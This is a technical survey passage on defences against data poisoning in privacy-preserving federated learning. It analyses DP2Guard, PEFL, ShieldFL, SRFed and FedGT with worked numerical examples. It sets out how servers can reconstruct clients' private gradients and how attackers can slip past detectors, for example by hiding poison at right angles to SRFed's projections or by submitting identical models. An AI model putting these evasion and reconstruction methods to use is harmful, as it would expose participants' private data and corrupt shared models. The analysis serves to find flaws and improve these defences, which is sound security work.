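The two features have very different scales. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, while the spectral score grows with the square of the gradient's length. In the six-client example, the spectral scores differ by 12 and the cosines by only 1.5, so the spectral score dominates the clustering. If all the gradients were a hundredth as long, the spectral scores would be 0.0004 and 0.0016, and the clustering would depend almost entirely on the cosines. Unless the server rescales the features, DP2Guard may in practice rely on only one of them.

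The distance check is meant to protect honest clients in rounds without an attack. Han and colleagues require only that α exceed 1, which may be too low. If honest clients' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, k-means splits them at 0.5. The two centres are then 0.5 apart, and clients are on average 0.125 from their own centre. Any α up to 4 would make the server reject the smaller cluster, even though every client is honest.

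It is also unclear how much influence rejected clients keep. Han and colleagues say that the server excludes them from the average, but their formula for the average includes all clients. If E and F start with a trust of 1, the formula gives them together 27% of the total weight after the first round and about 10% after five, compared with 33% without a defence. If the gradients were a hundredth as long, the distance Dis would be only 1.5, and E and F would each settle at 40% of an honest client's trust.

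One experiment suggests that malicious clients did keep some weight. On MNIST with 40% malicious clients, accuracy was only 70.2% with β = 0.9 and 77.8% with β = 0.1, whereas DP2Guard's main results with the same share of malicious clients were at least 95% on evenly divided data. Han and colleagues attribute the 70.2% to malicious clients staying trusted for too long. If the server had removed them all from the average, how fast their trust fell would not have mattered. So either the clustering missed many attackers, or the average included clients that the clustering had rejected.

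### Four attacks on three datasets

Han and colleagues tested DP2Guard with 50 clients over 300 rounds on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (photographs of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Between 10% and 40% of clients were malicious and used one of four attacks:

- In label flipping, each malicious client changed 30% of its labels.
- In the Fang attack, the attacker sees all honest gradients and knows how the server combines updates. It starts from the honest mean and moves each parameter in the opposite direction to its sign, as far as the server will accept.
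- Min-Max moves the malicious gradient as far as possible from the honest mean, but no further from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients are from each other.
- Min-Sum follows the same procedure but keeps down the sum of squared distances to the honest gradients.

These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 40% malicious clients and uneven data (a Dirichlet α of 0.5):

| Method | Label flipping | Fang | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
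|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 40.3% | 10.0% | 34.1% | 37.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 55.0% | 24.3% | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| FLTrust | 63.2% | 60.7% | 61.2% | 62.2% |
| ShieldFL | 64.5% | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.0% |
| DnC | 65.0% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 62.4% |
| DP2Guard | 66.4% | 64.5% | 65.7% | 66.2% |

DnC also uses singular value decomposition, but it needs to know the number of malicious clients in advance. On evenly divided data, DP2Guard reached 71.0% to 72.7% accuracy under the same attacks. Across all datasets, attacks and shares of malicious clients, it had or tied for the highest accuracy in 95 of 96 settings. The exception was the Min-Sum attack on clothing images with uneven data and 10% malicious clients, where ShieldFL reached 76.3% and DP2Guard 76.0%.

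DP2Guard often led by only a percentage point or two, and such small differences in these results deserve little weight. On evenly divided clothing images, for example, ShieldFL's accuracies at the four shares of malicious clients are 79.3%, 78.6%, 78.4% and 76.9% under both the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks, although separate training runs rarely match that closely.

The results also provide little evidence about targeted poisoning. Three of the attacks aim to ruin the model in general. For the fourth, which is targeted, Han and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which such an attack may barely lower. They give no attack success rates, detection rates or counts of rejected honest clients, and they did not test backdoors.

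Of the four attacks DP2Guard tests, the Fang attack is the closest to an adaptive one. DP2Guard claims that its trust score works particularly well against clients that alternate between honest and malicious rounds, but none of the four attacks does this. By its formula, a client that alternated between an honest gradient and E's would still have 46% of an honest client's trust in the rounds in which it attacked. Publishing the weights may help such a client further, because it can read its own weight after each round and learn how much poisoning the detector tolerates.

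### Why DP2Guard is cheap

A DP2Guard client only has to generate random numbers, add them and send two vectors of ordinary numbers. ShieldFL clients encrypt every entry, which produces ciphertexts much larger than the original numbers. When Han and colleagues increased the number of clients from 50 to 200, DP2Guard's computing time and communication grew in proportion and stayed close to those of plain averaging.

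Like FLAME's servers, the second server compares every pair of clients, but it does so in plaintext, on gradients missing only their common mean.

### What the second server can work out

The published equations imply that the second server can recover every client's gradient exactly, without colluding with anyone. Take three clients with gradients of 2, 3 and 10, and suppose first that only the first server centres its shares, as the overview of DP2Guard describes:

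| Client | Gradient | First share | Second share | Mask | First server receives | Second server receives | First server forwards | Second server's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | −3 | 7 | 12 | −10 | 6 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 4 | −7 | −3 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The mean of 12, −1 and 7 is 6, so the first server forwards 6, −7 and 1. The second server adds its own shares and gets −4, −3 and 4. Each result is that client's gradient minus 6. The masks are gone, and the gradients are now hidden only by one unknown number, which is the same for all three clients.

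The second server can work out that number from the published average. If the three clients have equal weight, the average is 5. The second server's numbers average −1, so the common number must be 5 − (−1) = 6. Adding 6 back gives 2, 3 and 10.

In the detailed equations, both servers centre their shares. The second server then gets −3, −2 and 5, which are the gradients minus their mean of 5, and it can recover them in the same way. Unequal trust weights don't help either. If h_i = g_i − c is what the second server sees, c is the common vector and the weights τ_i add up to 1, then

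$$\sum_i \tau_i g_i - \sum_i \tau_i h_i = c$$

The first sum is the published average. The second server can compute the second sum because it chose the weights. With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, for example, the published average is 3.25 and the weighted sum of −3, −2 and 5 is −1.75, so c is again 3.25 − (−1.75) = 5. The calculation is separate for each parameter, so it also works for a network with millions of them.

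This contradicts a theorem in *DP2Guard*, which states that neither server learns anything about an individual gradient as long as the two don't collude. Han and colleagues argue for the theorem by replacing the messages each server receives with random vectors, one type at a time, and claiming that the server could not detect the change. When they replace the centred shares that the first server forwards, they argue that the second server can't detect this because it never receives the raw gradients or the first server's masked shares.

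But the second server holds the matching shares and adds them to whatever it receives. In a real round, the sums for honest clients tend to resemble one another, whereas after the replacement they would be random. The second server could tell the difference by running DP2Guard's own detector, which works only because the forwarded shares carry information about the gradients. The first server, by contrast, receives only masked shares, the weights and a weighted sum, so it learns nothing beyond the average.

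Han and colleagues also tried to reconstruct MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from what a curious server sees, and obtained only noise. This is expected when the attack uses a single masked share, but the second server can do better by combining the centred gradients with the published average. When a server colluded with a client, the reconstructions showed some traces of the originals, which Han and colleagues considered too degraded for a successful attack. They do not specify which server colluded. The equations imply that the second server can recover the exact gradients, from which an attacker could reconstruct images as well as if there were no masking.

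Withholding the average from the second server would not be enough to repair the protocol, because the server would still know the difference between any two clients' gradients, such as 10 − 2 = 8 for C and A. If A colluded with the server and revealed its gradient of 2, the server could work out all the others. Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in ShieldFL, and researchers have also broken other two-server schemes.

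## PEFL and SRFed: how much a detector reveals to the server

DP2Guard's second server can recover every gradient because the detector gives it the differences between clients. Liu and colleagues presented PEFL in 2021 as the first system to detect poisoning on encrypted gradients, but one of its two servers can also read every gradient. SRFed, a 2026 design, has a single server and is meant to show it only a few numbers per client.

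### PEFL's two servers

PEFL uses homomorphic encryption, and a trusted key centre hands out the keys. Each client encrypts its gradient with the cloud platform's public key but sends the result to a second server, the service provider. The service provider therefore holds gradients it cannot read, while the cloud platform holds the decryption key but no gradients. PEFL assumes that both servers are honest but curious and that nobody colludes.

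In each round, the servers carry out three steps. In each step, the service provider masks the encrypted gradients with random numbers, called pads, and the cloud platform decrypts the padded values and calculates with them.

- SecMed finds the median of each gradient entry across all clients. The service provider adds the same pad r_k to entry k of every client's gradient and subtracts it from the median that comes back.
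- SecPear scores each client by the correlation between its gradient and the vector of medians. The service provider multiplies every entry of client i's gradient by the same pad p_i.
- SecAgg adds up the gradients, weighted by these scores. The service provider adds the same pad s_i to every entry of client i's gradient. Despite its name, this step is not the secure aggregation protocol described earlier.

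The score is the Pearson correlation, which equals the cosine similarity of two vectors after subtracting each vector's own average from its entries:

$$\rho(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\sigma(x)\,\sigma(y)}$$

Like cosine similarity, this score does not depend on length, so the cloud platform can compute it correctly from gradients multiplied by a positive pad. If most clients are honest, the medians stay within the range of honest values, as does the median length in FLAME.

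### Reading a gradient through two pads

Schneider, Suresh and Yalame (2024), in *Comments on "Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Poisoning Adversaries"*, show that each step leaks information to the cloud platform and that SecPear and SecAgg together reveal everything. Suppose client A's gradient is (2, 3, 7), its pad in SecPear is 4 and its pad in SecAgg is 11:

| Entry | True gradient | Seen in SecPear (× 4) | Seen in SecAgg (+ 11) |
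|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 7 | 28 | 18 |

The cloud platform sees only the last two columns. Adding a pad does not change the difference between two entries, so the first two entries of the true gradient must differ by 14 − 13 = 1. In SecPear they differ by 12 − 8 = 4, so the pad there must be 4. Dividing the SecPear column by 4 gives 2, 3 and 7. If a₁ and a₂ are two values from SecPear and b₁ and b₂ are the matching values from SecAgg, the pad is

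$$p_i = \frac{a_2-a_1}{b_2-b_1}$$

The calculation works for any gradient with two unequal entries. It takes a single round and needs no help from a client.

SecMed is also weak on its own. Every client uses the same pad for a given entry, so the cloud platform learns the exact differences between clients' gradients. If the platform registers as a client, it can subtract its own gradient from the padded version to obtain all the pads, and with them everyone's gradients. Schneider and colleagues consider registering this way compatible with an honest-but-curious server, though it stretches the assumption that servers and clients don't collude.

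If the platform combines SecMed and SecPear, it needs to know only one number to recover every client's gradient. For example, if it knows that A's first entry is 2, it can work out the pad on the first entry and read that entry for every client. Comparing those values with the SecPear column gives each client's multiplier, which the platform can use to recover the rest of that client's gradient.

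Giving each client a different pad would stop these leaks but break the calculations. If three clients have entries of 2, 3 and 10 and share a pad of 6, the platform receives 8, 9 and 16. The median is 9, and subtracting 6 gives the correct median, 3. With separate pads of 6, 1 and 9, it receives 8, 4 and 19. The median is 8, which belongs to the first client, and subtracting that client's pad gives 2 instead of 3. Using a separate multiplier for each entry would similarly distort the correlation.

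Schneider and colleagues first published their analysis in January 2023. By September 2024, PEFL had 206 citations. Schneider and colleagues name four later papers that repeated its errors or reused its methods. They suspect that few people had seen their analysis, so they released it again.

### ShieldFL and the shared reference

In June 2025, Wu and colleagues traced the leaks in several two-server schemes to a common cause. These schemes compare every client with the same reference vector and hide the comparisons too weakly. PEFL and the secret-sharing scheme LSFL both use the median gradient as the reference. Wu and two colleagues had already reported the leak in LSFL in 2024. In *Vulnerabilities of NSPFL*, Wu, Luo and colleagues also report shortcomings in the privacy protection and data-integrity checks of another scheme, NSPFL.

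The 2025 analysis focuses on ShieldFL, whose two servers each hold half of the decryption key. ShieldFL compares every client's gradient with the combined gradient from the previous round. It treats the gradient that agrees least as its example of poisoning, then gives each client less weight the more its gradient resembles this example.

For each comparison, the first server adds the same noise to the client's gradient and to the reference. The second server decrypts both and can subtract one from the other to cancel the noise, even though the first server draws new noise for each client. If a client's entry is 0.3, the reference is 0.1 and the noise is 0.6, the second server sees 0.9 and 0.7 and learns that the client's entry is 0.2 above the reference. It learns this difference for every entry of every client, so it could compute all the gradients if it knew the reference.

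That reference is hard to keep secret, because every client receives the previous round's combined gradient to update its model and could pass it on. The second server could get it too, by registering as a client. The server can also tell which client supplied the example of poisoning, because comparing that gradient with itself produces two identical masked vectors.

Wu and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no such help. All gradients in ShieldFL have length 1, which gives the server equations for their unknown entries. Wu and colleagues count 2n + 1 equations for n clients, enough to solve for a gradient with 2n + 1 entries. But n of these equations express the length of the same vector, the previous combined gradient, so the number of distinct equations is closer to n + 1. Even with 2n + 1 equations, 100 clients would provide only 201, far too few for a network with thousands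 of parameters. For larger models, the server would have to guess one gradient or obtain it by other means.

### What the repair costs

Wu and colleagues say that ShieldFL cannot use different noise for the two vectors, because that would make the similarity wrong. But the first server could correct the error. Suppose it hides 2 as 2 + 4 and 3 as 3 + 1. The second server multiplies 6 by 4 and returns 24. The first server knows the noise values, 4 and 1, so it can subtract 2·1 + 3·4 + 4·1 = 18 to get the correct product, 6. It can calculate the terms containing 2 and 3 without decrypting them, since ShieldFL's encryption allows multiplication by a known number. ShieldFL needs only sums of such products, called dot products, because its gradients all have length 1.

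Their own repair instead replaces the encryption with CKKS, a homomorphic scheme that can multiply two encrypted numbers. The first server multiplies each gradient by the reference under encryption and adds fresh noise to the products. The second server helps decrypt the noisy products, adds them up and returns the total. The first server then subtracts the noise to obtain the similarity. It learns a few similarities per client, while the second server sees only random-looking products.

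The repaired scheme also needs much less communication than ShieldFL. ShieldFL needs at least 6,144 bits to encrypt one gradient entry. The repaired scheme uses CKKS, which packs 2,048 entries into a ciphertext of two polynomials, each with 2,048 coefficients of 56 bits, or 112 bits per entry. For each client and round, ShieldFL sends about 13 ciphertexts per entry, while the repaired scheme sends about five per block of 2,048 entries. For a model with a million parameters, that is roughly 10 gigabytes with ShieldFL and 70 megabytes with the repaired scheme. Comparing a client with the reference takes two exchanges between the servers instead of four.

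It is less clear how well the repaired scheme protects the model. The June 2025 paper announces experiments but reports no accuracy figures. A revised version says the scheme mitigates attacks by clients who adjust their malicious gradients to the honest ones, but leaves adaptive backdoor attacks to future work. The scheme still depends on a trusted centre to generate all the keys.

The repair keeps ShieldFL's way of finding poisoning, which can exclude honest clients. Even when every client is honest, the servers treat the gradient that agrees least with the previous round as the example of poisoning. Among the eight hospitals described earlier, this gradient would come from G or H, the two rare-disease centres. Their gradients point in the same direction, so both would have a similarity of 1 to the example. ShieldFL bases each client's weight on 1 minus this similarity, so neither centre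 would influence the model.

### Functional encryption

*SRFed* (Lu, 2026) avoids the second server by using functional encryption. A functional key reveals only the result of one chosen calculation on the encrypted data, whereas an ordinary key reveals all of the data. In SRFed, the calculation is a dot product between a layer of the client's model and the same layer of the global model.

In a simplified example, a client's layer has two parameters, (3, 1), and the global layer is (4, 3). The client adds the secret random numbers 7 and 2 to its parameters and submits the result, (10, 3), along with the key 7·4 + 2·3 = 34. The server computes 10·4 + 3·3 = 49 and subtracts the key to get 15. This is the dot product of the two layers, 3·4 + 1·3, but neither the submission nor the key reveals the client's individual parameters to the server.

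The real scheme puts these numbers in exponents. It encrypts a parameter x_k as

$$c_k = (1+N)^{x_k}\,g^{r_k} \bmod N^2$$

where N is the product of two large primes, g is a public number and r_k is a secret random number. With the global parameters y_k and the key Σ r_k y_k, the server calculates

$$\prod_k c_k^{\,y_k}\cdot g^{-\sum_k r_k y_k} = (1+N)^{\sum_k x_k y_k} = 1+N\sum_k x_k y_k \pmod{N^2}$$

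The server subtracts 1 and divides by N to get the dot product. An earlier functional encryption scheme, used in ESB-FL, required a slow search at this point and a trusted third party to issue keys. In SRFed, clients make the keys themselves.

### Who chooses the primes

SRFed has a serious problem in its set-up. Lu has the server run the procedure that chooses the two primes whose product is N. Knowing these primes, the server can decrypt all the parameters without a functional key, using the standard decryption method of Paillier, the encryption system that SRFed builds on.

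With the primes 3 and 5, N = 15 and N² = 225. If g = 199 and r = 1, the parameter 2 becomes 16² × 199, which leaves a remainder of 94 when divided by 225. The server knows the primes, so it can calculate the smallest number divisible by both 3 − 1 and 5 − 1, which is 4. It then raises 94 to the fourth power, which leaves a remainder of 121 when divided by 225. Finally, (121 − 1)/15 = 8, and 8/4 = 2, the client's parameter.

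An honest-but-curious server would keep the primes, since the protocol doesn't tell it to delete them. The clients could fix this by generating N jointly. A trusted party could also generate N, but SRFed was meant to remove the need for one.

In the final step, the server adds up the accepted models. According to the equations, each client sends one key that works for all its parameters, which is only possible if the client uses the same random number r for all of them. The server could then divide one ciphertext by another, which cancels g^r and reveals the difference between the two parameters. Elsewhere, Lu uses a separate random number for each parameter, which is safe but requires a separate key for each one. The paper's communication estimate does not include these keys.

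The clients' keys contain hidden terms that cancel only when every client responds, as with the pairwise masks of secure aggregation. A client that lost its connection would therefore block the sum. A malicious client would also block it by refusing to send its key, even if the server had just rejected that client.

### Projections and clusters

If someone else generates N and clients use separate random numbers, the server learns only the dot products and the combined model. It divides each dot product by the length of the global layer:

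$$V_i^{(l)} = \frac{\langle W_i^{(l)},W^{(l)}\rangle}{\lVert W^{(l)}\rVert}$$

Here W is the global model, W_i is client i's trained model and l is the layer. The result is the projection, the length of the client's layer along the direction of the global layer. In the example, it is 15/5 = 3. If the client's update is u = W_i − W, the projection for each layer is ‖W‖ + ⟨u, W⟩/‖W‖. The first term is the same for every client, so the projections differ only in how far each client's update extends in the direction of the global model.

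Each layer gives one number per client, so Lu's MNIST network gives four and the CIFAR-10 network gives five. The server runs k-means on these numbers to divide the clients into K clusters. It then calculates the average cosine similarity between each cluster's members and its centre, and rejects the cluster with the lowest average. Lu does not give the value of K.

Clients also add a small number η to every parameter so that the server doesn't see the exact global model or dot products. η is the same for all clients and rounds except the last, when it is 0. This adds little protection, because η has to be small compared with the parameters to avoid disturbing the clusters. The server could also learn η. If training left a parameter unchanged in the first round, the server would see the parameter's known starting value plus η, and any client could tell the server what η is.

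### Tests on uneven data

Lu tested SRFed with 20 clients over 100 rounds. The share of malicious clients ranged from 0% to 50%. These clients relabelled handwritten 0s as 4s in MNIST, or aeroplanes as deer in CIFAR-10. The main measure was source accuracy, the share of images in the attacked class that the model still labelled correctly.

On very uneven MNIST data (α = 0.2) with 50% malicious clients, source accuracy was 70% for SRFed and almost 0% for the other six methods, which included ShieldFL, FoolsGold and plain averaging. Those six still had overall accuracy above 80%, because their errors were mostly on one of the ten digits. On moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data (α = 0.6), SRFed kept source accuracy at 70% or more for every share of malicious clients, while the others fell towards 0%. On very uneven CIFAR-10 data, SRFed did best but did worse as the number of attackers rose.

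In a second attack, malicious clients added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to their models. On MNIST, every method kept accuracy above 90% with up to 20% malicious clients. With 30% or more, only SRFed and a method that takes the median of each parameter stayed above 90%. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of most methods fell below 30%, while SRFed stayed accurate.

The results at 50% are surprising because Lu's proof of robustness assumes that most clients are honest. The rejection rule does not use cluster size, so it can work without an honest majority if malicious clients happen to form the less uniform cluster. Lu did not report how many malicious or honest clients the server rejected, and did not test against backdoors or adaptive attackers.

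Training on MNIST without malicious clients took these average times over ten runs:

| | SRFed | ShieldFL | ESB-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and encryption by clients | 19.5 h | 14.2 h | 5.2 h |
| Detection and aggregation | 9.1 h | 52.0 h | 31.4 h |
| Communication | 0.1 h | 1.5 h | 0.1 h |
| Total | 28.7 h | 67.7 h | 36.7 h |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 97.4% | 98.7% |

SRFed was faster overall than the other schemes, even ESB-FL, which does not look for poisoning. It saved time on the server but gave the clients more work. SRFed clients took 28 seconds to encrypt one model, compared with 19 for ShieldFL and 2.5 for ESB-FL. That delay may be a problem for phones.

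### Rejecting a cluster in every round

SRFed always rejects one cluster, even when all clients are honest. Auror and the main description of DP2Guard first check that the clusters are far enough apart. In the MNIST test without attackers, the rejections did no visible harm, as SRFed was slightly more accurate than ESB-FL, which keeps every client. But many clients in that test hold similar handwritten digits, so the remaining clients can make up for the rejected ones. It would be harder to make up for rejecting a hospital that has the only records of a disease. Lu also doesn't say how uneven the data was in the MNIST test.

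The choice of cluster is risky too. Lu expects malicious models to be more scattered than honest ones. FoolsGold and STAR-FL assume the opposite, that malicious clients are unusually alike. Under SRFed's rule, attackers can protect themselves by submitting identical models, as in this example with two layers and K = 2:

| Client | Projection, layer 1 | Projection, layer 2 | Similarity to cluster centre |
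|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 5 | 3 | 0.9998 |
| B (honest) | 5 | 4 | 0.993 |
| C (honest) | 6 | 3 | 0.995 |
| D and E (malicious) | 10 | 1 | 1 |

K-means separates the malicious clients, D and E, from the honest ones, A, B and C. The average similarity is exactly 1 for the malicious clients and 0.996 for the honest ones, so the server rejects A, B and C and builds the next model entirely from D and E. A lone attacker in its own cluster would also have a similarity of 1. With more clusters, the server would keep some honest clients, but it would still accept the attackers.

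In Lu's tests, the malicious clients trained on their own uneven data or added random noise, and neither attack exploits this rule. An adaptive attacker would also get feedback, because the server sends all clients a list showing whom it accepted.

### What the projection leaves out

An attacker can also hide poison in directions that the projection does not measure. If the global layer is (4, 3), an honest client that barely changes it has a projection of about 5. A malicious client could add (−3, 4), which is at right angles to the global layer. This changes its layer a great deal, to (1, 7), but the projection is still (1·4 + 7·3)/5 = 5, so it does not reveal the change to the server.

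A layer with 1,000 parameters has 999 independent directions at right angles to the global layer. A client that controls its software knows the global model, so it can compute an honest update, keep that update's projection in every layer and put the poison into the remaining directions. On MNIST, matching the honest projections would mean satisfying four equations, however many parameters the network has.

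SRFed does not limit the length of an update either. Adding (−30, 40) instead of (−3, 4) gives (−26, 43), whose projection is also 5. An attacker could scale up an update this way to replace most of the global model in a single round. Clipping would limit this attack in FLAME. The server could request projections onto additional directions, which would make malicious updates harder to hide but reveal more about honest clients.

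Most of the noise in Lu's second attack was invisible in the same way. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in 10,000 parameters has a length of about 50, but typically moves the projection by only 0.5. SRFed's high accuracy under this attack suggests that the honest clients' projections were close enough for such a shift to stand out. An attacker who removed this shift would keep almost all of the noise.

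### What the server learns over many rounds

A single projection reveals little about a layer with many parameters. Over 100 rounds, the server gets 100 projections per layer, but it can't combine them to solve for the client's parameters, because the client submits a different model each time. Successive global models also tend to be similar, so many of the projections would contain nearly the same information.

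However, the client's data may stay the same throughout. Suppose the last layer has only three biases, for healthy, common disease and rare disease, and their global values are (1, 0, 0). The model then gives "healthy" a probability of 0.576. At specialist hospital G, 10% of records are labelled healthy, so the gradient for the first bias is 0.576 − 0.10 = 0.476. After one training step of size 1, G's first bias is 0.524, which is also its projection. The server knows the starting bias and the probability, so it can calculate the share of healthy records at G as 0.524 − 1 + 0.576 = 0.10.

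A later round with different global biases could provide a second equation. The three shares add up to 1, so two suitable rounds would be enough for the server to work out that 80% of G's records are cases of the rare disease. Real layers also contain weights, and clients take many training steps per round, so the server would get only an estimate and would need more rounds to improve it.

Lu's proof of confidentiality does not rule this out. Lu replaces the clients' models with random ones from the same distribution and argues that the server could not tell the difference. This covers what the ciphertexts reveal, but not how much the server could learn about one client by collecting that client's projections over time.

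## FedGT: identifying clients from the sums of overlapping groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that can identify individual malicious clients without receiving separate data about any of them, whereas SRFed's server receives a few numbers about each client. Clients belong to overlapping groups, and secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of each group's models. The server tests each sum for signs of poisoning and uses the pattern of results to work out which clients are probably malicious. FedGT is meant for up to about 50 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that all take part in every round.

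### Seven clients in three groups

FedGT adapts group testing, which the economist Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 for finding the few defective members of a large population. For example, a laboratory can mix samples from many people and test the mixture once. A negative result clears all of them. If the groups overlap, the pattern of positive results can also indicate which person's sample caused them.

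Suppose a server wants to check seven clients with three tests. It writes each client's number in binary. Clients whose last digit is 1 join group 1, those whose middle digit is 1 join group 2, and those whose first digit is 1 join group 3:

| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
| Groups | 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

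Each group has four members. If groups 1 and 3 look poisoned and group 2 looks clean, the server can clear group 2's members, which are clients 2, 3, 6 and 7. Client 5 alone could produce this pattern, because it belongs only to groups 1 and 3. But clients 1 and 4 together would also produce it, as would client 5 with either or both of them. The server has to judge which explanation is most likely.

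### Groups from error-correcting codes

An assignment matrix A describes the groups. Its entry in row i and column j is 1 if client j belongs to group i, and 0 otherwise. For the seven clients,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0&1&0&1\\0&1&1&0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This is also the parity-check matrix of the Hamming code, which can correct one flipped bit in a block of seven. The receiver checks three overlapping sets of bits, and the failed checks give the position of the flipped bit in binary. FedGT takes its groups from published tables of such codes. In the code, two flipped bits in the same set cancel out because each check only tests whether a total is odd or even, whereas a group in FedGT counts as contaminated if it has one or more malicious clients.

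The main design has 15 clients in eight groups of four, so each client belongs to about two groups on average. Eight yes-or-no tests have 256 possible outcomes, but there are 455 ways to choose three malicious clients out of 15. Even perfect tests therefore can't always identify three malicious clients.

The tests are most informative when some groups are clean, because if every group contains a malicious client, no result can show that a client is benign. Xhemrishi and colleagues rate a design by the largest number of malicious clients that, placed at random, have at most a 20% chance of contaminating every group. The limit is five for the 15-client design and eight for a design with 30 clients in 12 groups of six. It is only one for the seven-client example, because two malicious clients contaminate all three groups in 12 of the 21 possible pairings.

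### Testing a group's model

The server needs a small set of correctly labelled examples, 100 in the experiments, to measure how well each group's summed model performs. It also applies PCA to the models' last layers and records each group's position along the main direction. Groups with the same number of malicious clients tend to have similar values.

K-means then clusters the groups by these two numbers. A group of four can contain between zero and four malicious clients, so the server tries up to five clusters. It uses a measure called the silhouette score to decide whether there is more than one cluster. For each group, this score compares the average distance a to the other members of its own cluster with the average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

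$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If the average score is below a threshold, the server treats all groups as one cluster and clears every client. Otherwise, it chooses the number of clusters with another measure, the Dunn index, which is higher when clusters are compact and far apart. The groups in the best-performing cluster test negative, and all other groups test positive.

Xhemrishi and colleagues set FedGT's silhouette threshold to 0.6 for two datasets and 0 for the third, although they describe the method as having no settings that need tuning. At 0, the Dunn index alone determines the number of clusters. That number is always at least two, so some groups test positive even when every client is honest.

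In the label-flipping tests, the server also measured performance only on the class under attack, though it would not normally know which class that was. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest monitoring every class instead. With 100 examples spread over ten classes, each class has only about ten, so a single misread image changes that class's result by about ten percentage points. Monitoring all ten classes would also create more chances for a false alarm. Ordinary examples would not reveal a backdoor that needs a trigger. FedGT can use other tests, but Xhemrishi and colleagues did not try any against backdoors.

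### From test results to suspects

To decide between explanations, the server estimates how likely each client is to be malicious. In the seven-client example, suppose the tests are always right and each client has a 10% chance of being malicious before testing. Given the results, the probability that client 5 is the only malicious client is 74%. Each pair among clients 1, 4 and 5 has a probability of 8%, and all three together have a probability of 1%. Adding up the probabilities of the explanations that include each client gives 92% for client 5 and 17% each for clients 1 and 4.

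FedGT does the same calculation but assumes that each test has a 5% chance of being wrong, so a negative result never clears a client completely. With 15 clients, there are 32,768 possible sets of attackers. The decoder avoids listing them all by adding one client at a time and tracking only which groups are contaminated so far. With eight groups, there are at most 256 combinations to track.

The server must also estimate how many clients are malicious. It chooses the number that best explains how many groups tested clean, but two numbers can fit equally well. In the example, one clean group is as likely with one malicious client (3 of 7 cases) as with two (9 of 21).

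FedGT has two rules for deciding whom to expel:

- The count rule expels the estimated number of malicious clients, starting with the most suspicious. If the estimate is one, it expels client 5.
- The threshold rule expels every client whose suspicion exceeds a certain level. A level of 50% would catch only client 5, while 15% would also catch clients 1 and 4, who may both be honest.

The server sets the threshold before training by simulating many attacks and choosing the value that minimises a weighted average of missed attackers and wrongly expelled clients. The two errors had equal weight in the experiments. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to wrongful expulsions when clients have unusual data, and more to missed attackers when an attack is powerful.

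### What overlapping sums reveal

Large groups do not guarantee privacy, because the server can add and subtract their sums to find one client's value. Suppose clients A, B and C hold 2, 3 and 12, and the server has the sums A + B = 5, A + C = 14 and B + C = 15. It can then calculate A's value as (5 + 14 − 15)/2 = 2.

If c_j is client j's model and u_i is the sum for group i, any combination of sums with weights b_i equals

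$$\sum_i b_i u_i=\sum_j (bA)_j\,c_j$$

A combination of group sums involves only the clients whose entries in bA are not zero. FedGT's privacy measure r is the smallest number of clients that any such combination involves, apart from combinations that cancel completely. Xhemrishi and colleagues conclude that clients have the same privacy as under secure aggregation with r clients. In the seven-client example, r is 4. Subtracting group 2 from group 1, for instance, cancels clients 3 and 7 but leaves clients 1, 2, 5 and 6. In the designs with 15 and 30 clients, r is 4 and 6 respectively, the same as the group size.

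Group size therefore sets the balance between privacy and detection. With groups of one, FedGT is ordinary federated learning, where r is 1 and the server sees every model and can test each client separately. With a single group of all n clients, FedGT is full secure aggregation, where r is n but the server can't tell clients apart.

However, r overstates the privacy, because the server can infer more than it can calculate by adding and subtracting. Group testing can find any unusual client, whether or not it is malicious. Suppose the seven clients are hospitals, and only hospital 5 treats a rare disease, which accounts for 80% of its records. As in the earlier hospital example, the model starts with a probability of 1/3 for the disease. The gradient for the disease's bias is then 0.33 at the other hospitals and −0.47 at hospital 5. The group 2 gradients add up to 1.33, while those of groups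 1 and 3 each add up to 0.53. The server can infer that hospital 5 probably treats the disease and that 80% of its records are cases. A single sum over four hospitals would show that at least one of them treats the disease, but not which one.

The measure also covers only the group sums from one round. If the server expels client 5, it later receives the sum of the other six clients' models. Subtracting group 2's sum from this would leave only the sum for clients 1 and 4. The result is exact only if the models have not changed since the earlier round, but they change less as training converges.

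### Label flipping with 15 clients

Xhemrishi and colleagues tested FedGT on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ISIC2019, a dataset of skin lesion photographs. They divided the first two evenly among 15 clients. The skin photographs came from six imaging systems, so clients had different mixes of diagnoses and different amounts of data. Up to five clients relabelled handwritten 1s as 7s, horses as deer, or melanomas (a skin cancer) as harmless moles. The server ran the group test once, in the first round for MNIST and in the fifth for the others.

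They compared FedGT with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all clients' models. Outliers affect it less than they affect an average. The server can approximate it from secure sums, without identifying anyone. In the preprint of *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) give these attack success rates, with the model's accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset | Malicious clients | No defence | Geometric median | FedGT, count rule | FedGT, threshold rule | All attackers removed |
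|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 3.2% (89.5%) | 0.2% (90.3%) | 1.5% (89.8%) | 0.1% (90.1%) | 0.0% (90.3%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 17.6% (80.1%) | 11.1% (81.0%) | 4.3% (80.8%) | 4.9% (79.0%) | 3.6% (81.1%) |
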